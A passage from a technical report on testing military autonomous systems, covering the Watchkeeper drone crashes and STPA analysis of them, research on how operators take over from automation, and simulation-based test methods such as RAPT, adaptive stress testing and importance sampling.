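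Each time the aircraft reached the connect point, the lasers reflected off cloud just beneath it. The altimeters had an effective range of 50 metres at most, so they could hardly have measured the true height of about 110 metres. The computer still accepted readings of less than a metre without checking them against GPS or air pressure, and opened the ground touch window.

| Approach | Altimeter readings | Master override | Computer's landing record | Result |
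|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 15:38 | 0.53 m and 0.85 m | Off | No touchdown | Automatic abort |
| Second, 15:42 | 0.25 m and 0.78 m | Off | Touchdown, then a bounce | Automatic abort |
| Third, 15:49 | 0.34 m and 0.94 m | On | Touchdown, a bounce, then "on ground" | Crash |

On the second and third approaches, the aircraft was above its glide path at the connect point and dipped sharply to reach it, taking *G* above 7. The second approach ended safely because the computer aborted when the aircraft failed to start rolling along the runway. The crew saw the caution "Land Status Timeout", as they had on the first approach. They discussed the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight, then selected master override so that the aircraft would not abort again.

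On the third approach, the computer recorded the aircraft as on the ground when it was still 325 feet (99 metres) up. It kept flying the approach normally because it would not start its post-landing actions until the aircraft reached 7 metres. After 36 seconds the computer found that the altimeters were unreliable and stopped using them, but it did not correct the false landing record that their readings had made possible. At 7 metres the computer lowered the nose, and the aircraft hit the runway at a 35-degree angle.

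The crew had 57 seconds between the false landing record and the dive. If they had ordered an abort in that time, the computer would have reset the record and the aircraft would have climbed away. But their screens showed the timeout caution they had already seen twice, plus a brief "Air Jump" message for the supposed bounce. They had set the override so that the landing would continue despite such cautions. Once the dive began, they had 1.7 seconds, less than people usually need to take over from automation.

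The crew could have waited, because WK006 had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five. But the captain was worried about the approaching darkness, and the ground team had not done the night launch they needed to stay current. Nobody expected the weather to improve soon, though the crew did not ask the Met Office. A second part of the inquiry, also by the Defence Safety Authority (2016), criticised the unit's flying supervision and record-keeping. The supervisor was not qualified on Watchkeeper and relied on the captain and the authorising officer to decide whether to launch.

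### WK050, June 2018

The third case involved the opposite error. On 13 June 2018 WK050 touched down at Aberporth well beyond its planned landing point. Forces News reports that the computer failed to register the landing and aborted automatically as the aircraft neared the end of the runway. The engine powered up and the aircraft climbed. The pilot cut the engine at a height of 12 metres, and the aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres beyond the planned landing point.

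Each action made sense on its own. An aircraft that has not landed by the end of the runway should climb and try again, and a pilot should cut the engine if an aircraft that has landed unexpectedly powers up. The aircraft crashed because the pilot cut the engine after the attempt to climb had put it in the air. If the pilot had left the engine running, the aircraft would, by design, have climbed to a go-around point, from which the crew could have attempted another landing.

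### The computer's record and the crew's expectation

The table compares the three losses. The crews' expectations are partly inferred from what they did, and their options, in the last column, are judged without assuming that they knew how the software worked.

| Aircraft | Computer's record | Crew's expectation | Who held authority | Reasonable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WK031 | On the ground, at 3 to 5 m | The aircraft was still landing, and the override would help it finish | The computer flew; only the crew could abort | Setting the override, if another circuit seemed riskier |
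| WK006 | On the ground, from 99 m down | The aircraft was still landing, and the override would stop a needless abort | The computer flew; only the crew could abort | Waiting, and finding out why the aircraft had aborted twice |
| WK050 | In the air, while on the runway | The aircraft had landed and should stop | The computer could start a climb; the pilot could cut the engine | Cutting the engine on the runway, but letting the aircraft climb once it was airborne |

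Watchkeeper's crews, like Patriot's, had too little information to know when to intervene. Most importantly, they did not know whether the computer had recorded a landing. They could see that the aircraft had aborted, but they could not tell from "Land Status Timeout" that the abort had prevented a false landing.

### Why separate tests would pass

The software had already been through a demanding approval process. Watchkeeper was years late partly because certification was stricter than expected, and in 2013 the Military Aviation Authority confirmed that it was airworthy. The landing software also met its specification. It opened the window when the altimeters gave a valid reading below 1 metre, and it registered a touchdown when *G* exceeded 7. The landing routine would pass a bench test that used those numbers. The specification was at fault because it did not account for an altimeter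 measuring the distance to a cloud.

The crew could also pass a test. Examiners might simulate low cloud and repeated aborts, and check whether the crew followed the reference cards, consulted the authorising officer and landed the aircraft. If the simulated altimeters always gave the true height, using master override would produce a good landing. The crew would then have learned that the override was a safe way out of the situation that destroyed WK006.

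WK006 made three approaches, each with one more condition than the last. On the first, there was cloud under the connect point, and the aircraft went round safely. The second added a dip in the altimeter reading sharp enough to register as a touchdown, and the aircraft again went round. The third added master override. Only the combination of all three destroyed the aircraft, so a test plan that covered only pairs of conditions could have missed the crash. Testing the software and the crew separately makes missing it more likely, because software testers have no reason to set the override and crew examiners have no reason to introduce false altimeter readings.

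### Applying STPA to WK006

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding such combinations before they cause an accident. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from the idea that accidents can happen when every component works as designed but the components control one another badly. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give, withhold, mistime or stop it too soon. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might make each of these mistakes.

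In the WK006 crash, the loss is a destroyed aircraft, the hazard is a dive close to the ground, and the controllers are the crew and the flight computer.

| Control action | If given | If withheld | If mistimed | If stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew order a landing | Cloud at the connect point can cause a false height reading | The aircraft stays up and burns fuel | The crew start at their booked time instead of when the cloud lifts | The aircraft needs another circuit, with less fuel and daylight |
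| Crew set master override | The computer cannot abort a false landing | The aircraft aborts again in low cloud | The crew set it before they know why the aircraft aborted | An automatic abort may start close to the ground |
| Crew order an abort | The aircraft climbs and the computer resets its record | A false landing record stays in place | After the dive starts, too little height remains | A new landing order turns the aircraft off its climb-out path |
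| Computer aborts | The aircraft climbs and the computer resets its record | The aircraft continues on a false landing record | A late abort leaves little height or runway | Cutting the engine ends the climb |
| Computer lowers the nose | In the air, the aircraft dives | After a real landing, the nose wheel grips poorly | Before touchdown, the aircraft dives | The nose wheel may lose grip before the aircraft stops |

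Analysts can work backwards from the dive in the last row. The computer lowers the nose in the air only if it has wrongly recorded a landing. It records a landing only if the window is open and *G* is high enough, and the window opens when the altimeter reads below 1 metre. The analysts would next ask what could make an altimeter read too low. A faulty altimeter would have the same effect as cloud, so they could discover the weakness without thinking of cloud. The second row shows that master override suppresses the aborts that would interrupt this sequence.

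Given these two findings, the computer should not record a landing or lower the nose unless a separate measurement, such as GPS height, also puts the aircraft near the runway. Master override should not disable that check, just as a monitor that acts without the operator has to keep working when the operator is mistaken. The display should also show the crew when the computer has recorded a landing, because that message at 99 metres would have given them a clear reason to abort.

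STPA is easier to apply after a crash, when everyone knows which row of the analysis to follow. An analysis of the whole aircraft would produce hundreds of entries. The method gives no probabilities for ranking them, and it can miss anything analysts leave out of their diagram of controllers. Even so, it would have given Watchkeeper's testers a specific experiment to run. They could have simulated the aircraft at a height of 110 metres and above its glide path, with both altimeters reading half a metre and master override switched on. A few runs would probably have reproduced the crash, without searching trillions of combinations.

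### What the army changed

The Defence Safety Authority named three direct causes of the WK006 crash: cloud at the connect point, the use of altimeter readings there, and flawed landing logic. It recommended changing the software so that it could not register a touchdown or start post-landing actions while the aircraft was in the air. It also recommended reviewing the risks from false altimeter readings and advising crews on how to plan routes that avoid the dip after the connect point. These recommendations address the fault itself, whereas telling crews to avoid master override would have left the software able to register a false touchdown when a crew needed the override.

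The authority's head said the army should no longer regard Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’*. Two more Watchkeepers crashed in February and March 2017 after taking off from the same Welsh airport. Janes reports that the inquiries into those losses found shortcomings in the flight-control system and in cold-weather operation. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the authority, criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for not fully understanding how Watchkeeper worked and for using simulation and data too little. He also blamed them for "a disproportionate level of complexity to those who fly Watchkeeper".

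After WK050 was lost, the Ministry of Defence said it had acted on the problems. Outsiders have had difficulty checking this. The ministry released its report on the crash only in response to a freedom of information request, and withheld some passages because they would reveal a contractor's technical details or might harm relations with allies (Ministry of Defence, 2019).

The army kept flying the rest of the fleet. In June 2024, the British defence website Think Defence (2024) still described Watchkeeper as the army's means of finding distant targets for its corps and divisions. That November, the Defence Secretary, John Healey, announced that the army would retire it.

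## Experiments on people taking over from automation

The Patriot and Watchkeeper crews could have overruled their computers but did not do it in time. Accidents like theirs show how a handoff can fail but not how often, because nobody counts the handoffs that go well. In an experiment, a researcher can give many people the same automation, make it fail at a chosen moment and measure how each person responds.

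### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automated tasks there because they regarded operators as unreliable. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so they leave the operator with the ones they can't, as well as the monitoring duty that Hawley and colleagues called a "Catch-22".

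Automation deprives operators of practice, and manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may be clumsy when taking over. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal operation does. Bainbridge noted that operators in some plants arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency does not allow them that time. Even motivated people cannot keep their attention for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may need the most spending on operator training.

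If the uncrewed supply truck hands control to its operator once every 100 hours, an operator who supervises it for 1,500 hours a year gets 15 handoffs. If engineers make the truck ten times more reliable, the operator gets only one or two a year, usually in situations that the improved software still can't handle.

### Losing track of the situation

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, studied this loss in terms of "situation awareness", which covers perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A truck operator might see a stationary vehicle on the video, realise that it is blocking the only track, and foresee that the truck will have to stop beside a wood.

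Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They compared five levels of control:

1. The person decides alone.
2. The system recommends and the person decides.
3. The system acts if the person consents.
4. The system acts unless the person vetoes.
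5. The system acts alone.

The expert system then failed, and people had to decide for themselves. Those with low situation awareness took longer. People under full automation still perceived the basic facts about as well as those who worked by hand, but they understood them less well. This loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was switching from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

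A later experiment complicates this result. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had thirty people perform a simulated control task at various levels of automation, which failed several times. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions. But awareness was higher and workload lower when the computer chose among the options, perhaps because this left people free to watch the situation. Testers therefore cannot predict the effect on awareness without knowing which parts of the job are automated.

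In her review *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley called the general pattern an "automation conundrum". As engineers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to take over successfully when they have to.

Operators can fail to take over from automation even when they are watching the scene. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour, until the car ahead changed lane to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the road. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, many of them apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A test that recorded only where drivers were looking would not have detected these failures.

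### How long drivers take

Most of the evidence on how quickly people take over comes from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. It defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request or a critical event on the road to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

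Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to estimate the effect of each change on the average time.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver has a longer time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Driver is holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Driver's eyes were closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Driver is taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
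| Request uses sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s faster |
| Driver can anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster |

The results for closed eyes, sound and anticipation each rest on five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, although older people are slower in simple reaction tests. The result in the first row arises because drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors and settle into position. A slow takeover can therefore be careful, and a fast one may involve violent braking or steering. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well, and warn against treating a low average as a design target.

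Two features of the studies make the averages look better than they would in real handoffs. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of them had learned to expect a takeover. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, even though a safety analyst would most want to know about them.

Collisions depend on the slowest responses, which are hard to infer from an average alone. However, Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a higher average response time also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. A change that delays the typical driver's response by a second is therefore likely to delay the slowest responses by considerably more.

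### A time budget for the truck

Suppose the truck detects a hazard 10 seconds ahead and asks its operator to take over. The manoeuvre needs 4 seconds and the radio link adds a total delay of 1 second, so the operator has

10 − 4 − 1 = 5 seconds.

Assume that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. This shape suits response times because nobody responds in less than zero seconds, but a few people take very long. Let the median be 3 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.5. The chance that an operator takes more than 5 seconds is then

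P(*T* > 5) = 1 − Φ(ln(5/3) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.02) ≈ 0.15,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The typical operator takes over with 2 seconds to spare, yet about 15 per cent of handoffs fail. At one handoff per 100 hours, that makes about 1.5 failures per 1,000 hours.

| Case | Time for the operator | Median takeover time | Handoffs that fail | Failures per 1,000 hours |
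|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 s | 3 s | 15% | 1.5 |
| Link delay rises to 3 s | 3 s | 3 s | 50% | 5 |
| Operator is holding a device | 5 s | 4.3 s | 38% | 3.8 |
| Practice saves a second | 5 s | 2 s | 3% | 0.3 |
| Truck detects the hazard 19 s ahead | 14 s | 3 s | 0.1% | 0.01 |

Only the last case meets the target of one failure in 100,000 hours. It requires better sensors, because at 40 kilometres an hour the truck would have to recognise a hazard about 210 metres away instead of 110.

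The inputs are illustrative. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted the averages of their studies better than a normal curve, which is weaker than showing that it fits individual operators. The curve is probably least reliable for very slow responses. With these inputs, it puts the chance of an operator taking more than 30 seconds at about one in half a million, but operators fall asleep, leave their desks and attend to other trucks far more often than that.

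Despite the automation conundrum, more reliable automation can make the truck safer while making its operator worse at taking over. Suppose engineers cut handoffs tenfold, from one every 100 hours to one every 1,000. Even if the out-of-practice operator failed every one, that would be 1 failure per 1,000 hours, fewer than the original 1.5. The danger is that an army will count on the operator as a second safeguard and assume the success rate it measured when handoffs were common.

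### One operator supervising several aircraft

Armed forces want one person to supervise several uncrewed vehicles, so a request for help may arrive while the operator is busy with another vehicle. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested how many vehicles one operator could handle. They had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that flew themselves but could be retargeted in flight. With 16 missiles, operators did significantly worse on three performance measures and had lower situation awareness. Performance declined markedly once operators were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

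An operator at that threshold will be busy when about 70 per cent of unexpected requests arrive. With 5 seconds to respond, she would have to drop her current task almost at once, and some tasks, such as redirecting a missile, are dangerous to drop halfway.

A simple estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle is

*N* = *A* / *B* + 1,

where *A* is the time a vehicle can work unattended and *B* is the time the operator needs to deal with it. A drone that flies alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention would allow one operator to supervise 10. But drones also wait while the operator deals with others, or fails to notice that one needs help. If the average wait is 2 minutes, *B* becomes 3 and *N* falls to 4.

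Cummings and Paul Mitchell included such delays in a simulation in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). Their estimates of how many drones one operator could control fell by up to 67 per cent, mostly because of the time lost when operators didn't notice that a drone needed attention. The estimate still fell by 36 per cent for a highly automated system in which operators stepped in only for exceptions. The drones were all of one kind and operated independently. An operator could probably control fewer vehicles in a mixed force that was under attack and whose vehicles depended on one another.

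### How far driving results transfer

The truck's operator will probably take longer to understand the scene than a driver would. A driver sits in the vehicle, feels it move and has a wide view of the road, while the operator sees a delayed picture from a few cameras, possibly after looking at a different truck. But armies can select their operators, train them repeatedly and ban phones at the console, whereas carmakers have to accept almost anyone with a licence.

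Even for cars, the figures come mainly from simulators, where people know they cannot be hurt. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues trust the direction of an effect more than its size in seconds. Practice and an audible alarm will probably speed up drone operators too, but copying the 2.72 seconds into a military requirement would be unwise.

Military operators may also face a different kind of decision from drivers. A driver usually knows what to do about a stationary car and only has to do it in time, whereas the crew of Watchkeeper WK006 had 57 seconds but no clear reason to act. When an operator has to judge whether a track is hostile or an aircraft has really landed, experiments on understanding are more relevant than experiments on braking. The experiments on understanding tend to be smaller, and their tasks are less like combat.

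### How handoffs multiply the test cases

The five levels of control that Endsley and Kiris compared could serve as five control modes for the truck. The truck can change from each mode to any of the other four, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 directed transitions. Direction matters because an operator taking the wheel needs to understand the road, while an operator handing control back needs to know whether the truck can handle the road ahead.

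The outcome of each transition may also depend on the operator's workload, trust and training and on the quality of the link. With only three levels per factor, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, so the 20 transitions produce 20 × 81 = 1,620 handoff cases. In principle, each could occur in any of the 1.1 trillion combinations of weather, terrain and enemy action.

The operator may also be mistaken about which mode is active. A system with five modes has 25 combinations of actual and believed mode, and 20 of them are mismatches. In a mismatch, a command can have an effect the operator did not intend. Endsley cites an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. Its crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to enter an angle of 3.3 degrees.

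Programmers can model a radio delay quite well, but they have no comparable model of an operator's trust, which builds up over weeks of uneventful work and may collapse after one bad surprise. Putting a real person in the simulator helps, though a volunteer with an hour's experience of the truck lacks the habits of someone who has worked with it for a year.

Testing how operators respond to surprise takes especially many people, because each operator can supply only one first unexpected handoff. By the rule that *n* failure-free trials bound the failure rate at about 3/*n*, testers need some 3,000 handoffs without a failure to show that fewer than one in 1,000 fails. They would therefore need some 3,000 operators to test a single transition under one mix of conditions, about two-thirds as many people as took part in all 129 driving studies.

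### How testers measure a team

Testers can measure situation awareness by freezing the simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking the operator questions such as where the truck is, which mode it is in and what it will do next. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records. This shows whether the operator understood the situation before the handoff, which a successful outcome does not show because the operator may have been lucky. The interruption may make the operator more alert, so testers also need runs without it.

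The Department of Defense also recommends measuring factors such as workload, trust, communication and whether each team member knows who has authority. It recommends different tests depending on the person's role. When a person has to approve each action, testers should concentrate on whether the display supports an informed decision. When a person only supervises, testers should measure whether the system detects anomalies and raises an alert, and whether the person responds effectively.

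Testers also have to count the times an operator wrongly overrules the machine. Suppose the truck makes the wrong choice in 5 per cent of cases, and its operator catches 60 per cent of these errors but also overrules 2 per cent of its correct choices. The team's error rate is

0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.039,

or 3.9 per cent, only slightly better than the truck alone. If the operator overrules 4 per cent of the correct choices, the team's error rate rises to 5.8 per cent and the truck would do better without her. A test that presented only machine errors would have credited her with a 60 per cent success rate in both cases.

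The Department of Defense describes its models and measures for teams of people and machines as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Current assessments rely on single-use test cases and do not establish how to measure a team's effectiveness. Measuring reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters. Developers often build autonomy without sound internal logic for sharing authority with people, and test equipment often gives an incomplete view of the system's status and priorities. There are also few experienced operators to learn from. The recommended methods assume that human responses are predictable and apply from one setting to another, but the department admits that this assumption may not hold under stress.

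Analysts can look for some of these problems before anyone builds a prototype. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose drawing the person and the machine as two linked cycles of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Analysts then ask how each exchange of information between the two might go wrong, and trace the causes and consequences.

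Larwood and colleagues describe an imaginary program that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. The order might change too often, or take too long to understand. After several such experiences, the controller might ignore the program or accept its advice without understanding it. They did not test this on controllers, so the example provides questions for an experiment but no failure rates.

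### How much interfaces and training can recover

Designers can probably avoid much of this trouble. Endsley argues in *Situation awareness and the future of automation* that operators can keep their awareness and a manageable workload if designers carefully plan the interface and the division of work. The experiments offer some support for this. Operators kept a better understanding under intermediate levels of control than under full automation. Drivers took over faster after a sound than after a light, and those who had taken over once before were a second faster. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers rather than inventing new kinds of alert, which they expect to bring only small gains.

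If simulator practice makes the truck's operators one second faster at taking over, failed handoffs fall from 15 per cent to 3 per cent. Operators would have to repeat the sessions because the skill fades, and the sessions would have to include misleading displays and the false alarms that the Patriot crews had rarely practised handling.

The remaining 3 per cent is about thirty times too high for a target of one failure in 100,000 hours. Engineers could extend the sensors' range or have the truck stop by itself if nobody responds. Testers can check an automatic stop without recruiting thousands of operators. It turns most failed handoffs into delays, but it also makes the truck an easy target on a road under fire.

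## Uncrewed boats: looking for failures in simulation and at sea

Analysts using STPA work out on paper which experiments might reveal a failure. A computer can also search for such experiments by running simulations in batches and using the results of each batch to choose the next one. In 2017 engineers used this approach to plan trials of an underwater vehicle at a US Navy test range. In 2025 three of the Navy's trials with uncrewed surface boats went wrong, and their causes can be compared with what such a search can find.

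### How the Range Adversarial Planning Tool chooses tests

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US military, built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) with Pentagon money to help test ranges choose their few live trials. The tool looks for "performance boundaries", which *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) defines as test conditions where a small change causes a large change in the result. For example, an underwater vehicle may have to reach a goal and return before its battery runs down. If an obstacle moves slightly and closes a narrow channel, the vehicle may turn back or crash instead of getting through. A live trial far from any such boundary mostly confirms what the simulation already showed.

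Engineers start by telling RAPT which conditions to vary, such as the positions of obstacles, and how to score a mission. RAPT then works as follows:

1. It runs a batch of scenarios in a simulator that contains the vehicle's decision software.
2. It fits a statistical model to the results, which predicts the score of scenarios it has not run.
3. It picks new scenarios where the predicted score changes sharply and few earlier runs lie nearby, then returns to step 1.
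4. When the computing budget runs out, it groups the runs by outcome and pairs scenarios that are nearly alike but ended differently.
5. It ranks the pairs by how close together they are, and engineers select some for live trials.

Step 3 balances searching where the score changes sharply against searching where runs are sparse. Using only the first criterion would keep refining the first boundary found, and using only the second would spread runs evenly and gain nothing from the model. The first version of RAPT used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. This became too slow with many inputs, so a later version looks for places where the nearest earlier runs are far away and have different scores.

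A one-dimensional case shows why this saves effort. Suppose the vehicle collides if an obstacle is closer to its route than some unknown distance between 0 and 1,024 metres. Testers who space their runs evenly need about a thousand to find that distance to within a metre. If they test the midpoint, work out which half contains the unknown distance, and repeat, they need ten runs. The saving shrinks when more conditions vary, because the boundary becomes a curve or a surface and testers have to trace all of it.

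### How much the search saves

Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, compared the search with other ways of choosing runs. He used artificial functions with known boundaries, so he could count the runs each method needed to cover 90 per cent of the boundaries. The Sobol design in the table spreads runs evenly, and LOLA-Voronoi is an established adaptive method.

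| Measure | Sobol | LOLA-Voronoi | RAPT, Gaussian process | RAPT, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs needed, two inputs | 1,100 | 960 | 600 | 500 |
| Runs needed, three inputs | 26,200 | No figure | 21,300 | 12,100 |
| Share of 3,000 runs near a boundary, three inputs | 3.5% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 12.2% |

RAPT's better version needed a little under half as many runs as the even spread, with both two and three inputs. But adding the third input multiplied the number of runs by about 24 for both methods. The search therefore reduces the number of runs but not how fast that number grows as inputs are added, and Mullins and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot solve that problem.

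When Mullins added inputs that had no effect on the score, the nearest-neighbour search soon did no better than spreading the tests evenly. He mostly fixed this by estimating how strongly each input affects the result and giving less weight to the weak ones.

He then applied this version to a simulated underwater mission with 18 inputs, including tides, obstacles, a forbidden area and a time window for surfacing to transmit data. He submitted a million runs with each method, and more than 800,000 of each million were usable. Most of the boundary cases found by the even spread were on one common kind of boundary. The adaptive search found fewer of those and at least 50 per cent more of each rarer kind, but its boundary pairs were only 4 to 8 per cent closer together.

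One of these pairs shows how hard such failures are to foresee, because a shorter window for sending data led the vehicle to break a safety rule. In both scenarios the vehicle failed to get round a barrier and headed for the transmission area. With the shorter window, it gave up on the barrier earlier, saved fuel and completed its mission, but then became trapped between the barriers and the forbidden area. As its fuel ran low, its safety rules sent it home through the forbidden area.

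Randomness makes the boundaries between outcomes harder to find. Currents push a vehicle around and its position estimate drifts, so the same scenario can end differently each time. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. In one scenario, one run was a complete success, another ended in a safe return without completing the mission, and a third completed the mission but broke a safety rule. When they added enough randomness to an artificial function, the adaptive search did no better than evenly spread samples, because nearly every point looked like a boundary.

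They avoided this by replacing pass-or-fail scores with measurements such as the vehicle's closest distance to a waypoint. The boundaries then stayed in place even when navigation errors made the vehicle miss its target consistently. Engineers could see that the navigation was unreliable but the decisions were stable, so they knew which part to repair. They still have to choose suitable measurements, and because RAPT uses only outward behaviour, it can miss a changed decision that doesn't alter the vehicle's track.

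### From 123,000 simulations to 24 trials

In November 2017 the team took RAPT's recommendations to the Navy's range at Keyport, in Washington State. They had about 123,000 usable simulated runs but could make only 24 runs in the water. According to Mullins, they chose five boundary pairs, each meant to show a different change in behaviour, and simulated 2,000 slight variations of each chosen scenario. Most of the scenarios were closer to a boundary than the original search had indicated, and some were near boundaries it had missed.

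The simulator's tidal data had almost no relationship to the currents at Keyport, and the vehicle travelled at a different speed than in simulation. Two pairs of scenarios still behaved as predicted, though bad weather limited one pair to a single run of each scenario. In a third pair, the vehicle abandoned a waypoint in only one scenario, as predicted, but then followed a different route. In the remaining two pairs, both scenarios initially fell on the same side of the boundary. They differed as expected only after the team changed the transmission window or the starting battery level, and even then one vehicle turned back earlier than predicted.

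Mullins counts the demonstration as a success and describes it as the first study to run tests chosen by such a search in the field. The results support a narrower conclusion, that the simulator correctly predicted which kinds of change would occur but not always where. That is still useful to testers at a range with 24 runs available, but would be much less useful to a commander who wanted to know whether a particular mission was safe.

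The trials also did not test sensing. The team could not put large obstacles in the water, and the vehicle had no sonar to detect them, so engineers drew forbidden areas on a map and fed the software simulated sonar readings. In the earlier 18-input study, they had deliberately made the software's decision-making poor so that it would fail in varied ways. A search that easily finds failures in such software might need far more runs to find one in a mature product.

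### Covering interactions and finding likely failures

Combinatorial testing takes a different approach, covering every interaction between factors up to a chosen order. A plan that covers all pairs needs few runs, but WK006 crashed through a combination of three conditions. For 20 factors with four levels each, there are 1,140 sets of three factors, and each set has 64 combinations of levels, which makes 72,960 combinations to cover. A random run includes any particular one with probability 1/64, so the expected number missing after *n* runs is

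72,960 × (1 − 1/64)ⁿ.

This falls below one at about 710 runs, so some plan of that size covers every combination of three factors, and software can usually find a shorter one. By the same reasoning, about 3,600 runs suffice for every combination of four factors, still far fewer than 1.1 trillion. But the plan covers only the factors and levels that testers list. A three-way plan could have reproduced the Watchkeeper crash only if testers had included low cloud at the connect point as a factor. The plan may also include a dangerous combination only once, and if the vehicle fails in that combination one time in ten, testers will probably see it succeed.

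Adaptive stress testing deals with sequences of events. At each moment in a simulation, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust, a sensor error or a move by another vehicle. The program earns a reward if the sequence ends in failure and pays a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. Over many runs it learns to produce the likeliest path to failure, by maximising

log *P* = log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*ₜ),

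where *x*₁ to *x*ₜ are the disturbances, each with a probability that may depend on what has already happened.

Suppose a boat hits a pier if gusts push it five units sideways in total, and the strength of each gust follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. One gust of five units would cause a collision, as would five one-unit gusts in the same direction. Each gust of size *z* adds −*z*²/2 to the path's log-likelihood, apart from a constant, so the single gust scores −12.5 and the five small ones score −2.5 in total. The second path is therefore e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely, and engineers would do well to correct the boat's slow drift before worrying about freak gusts. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (2022) cites a 2015 application of the method to airborne collision-avoidance systems, the family that includes ACAS Xu.

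### Why estimating a failure rate takes so many runs

None of these searches shows how often a system will fail in use. In the Keyport simulations, 57 per cent of runs broke a safety rule, but that figure depends on where the engineers allowed forbidden areas to appear and on how many runs the search placed near boundaries.

The obvious way to estimate a rate is to draw scenarios at random, in the proportions expected in real use, and count the failures. If the true rate is *p*, the standard error of an estimate from *n* independent runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing by *p* gives the error as a share of the rate itself, which for small *p* is very nearly

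1 / √(*np*).

For this to be 10 per cent, *np* has to be 100, so testers must see about 100 failures. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that takes 10 million runs. The estimate would still fall within 10 per cent of the truth only about two times in three, and raising that to 95 per cent takes about 38 million runs. One boat running ten-minute live trials day and night would take 190 years to complete 10 million.

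Finding a single failure at random takes about 100,000 runs on average, a hundredth as many. A directed search may need far fewer, because it can choose scenarios by any method that finds failures. Engineers can confirm a failure by rerunning the scenario, whereas an estimated failure rate also depends on how often each scenario will occur in use.

Importance sampling brings some of that freedom to the estimation of rates. Testers deliberately run dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then reduce the weight of each failure to compensate:

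*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) *f*(*x*ᵢ) / *g*(*x*ᵢ).

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*th scenario, and *I* is 1 if the boat fails in it and 0 otherwise. The scenario has probability *f* in real use and *g* in the test programme. The method gives the right answer on average, as long as *g* is above zero for every scenario in which the boat could fail.

Suppose a boat meets a steep following sea on one voyage in 1,000 and fails on one in 100 of those voyages, so that its overall rate is 1 in 100,000. Testers simulate that sea in half their runs, which makes it 500 times too common, and give each failure a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 20,000 runs they can expect 10,000 steep seas and 100 failures, so their estimate is

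100 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 1 in 100,000,

with the same 10 per cent error that plain sampling needed 10 million runs to achieve.

Any mistake in *f* carries over into the estimate. If the boat actually meets that sea on one voyage in 100, it will fail ten times as often as the testers report, and more runs would not correct the error. In war, *f* also has to include the enemy's choices, which nobody can know beforehand.

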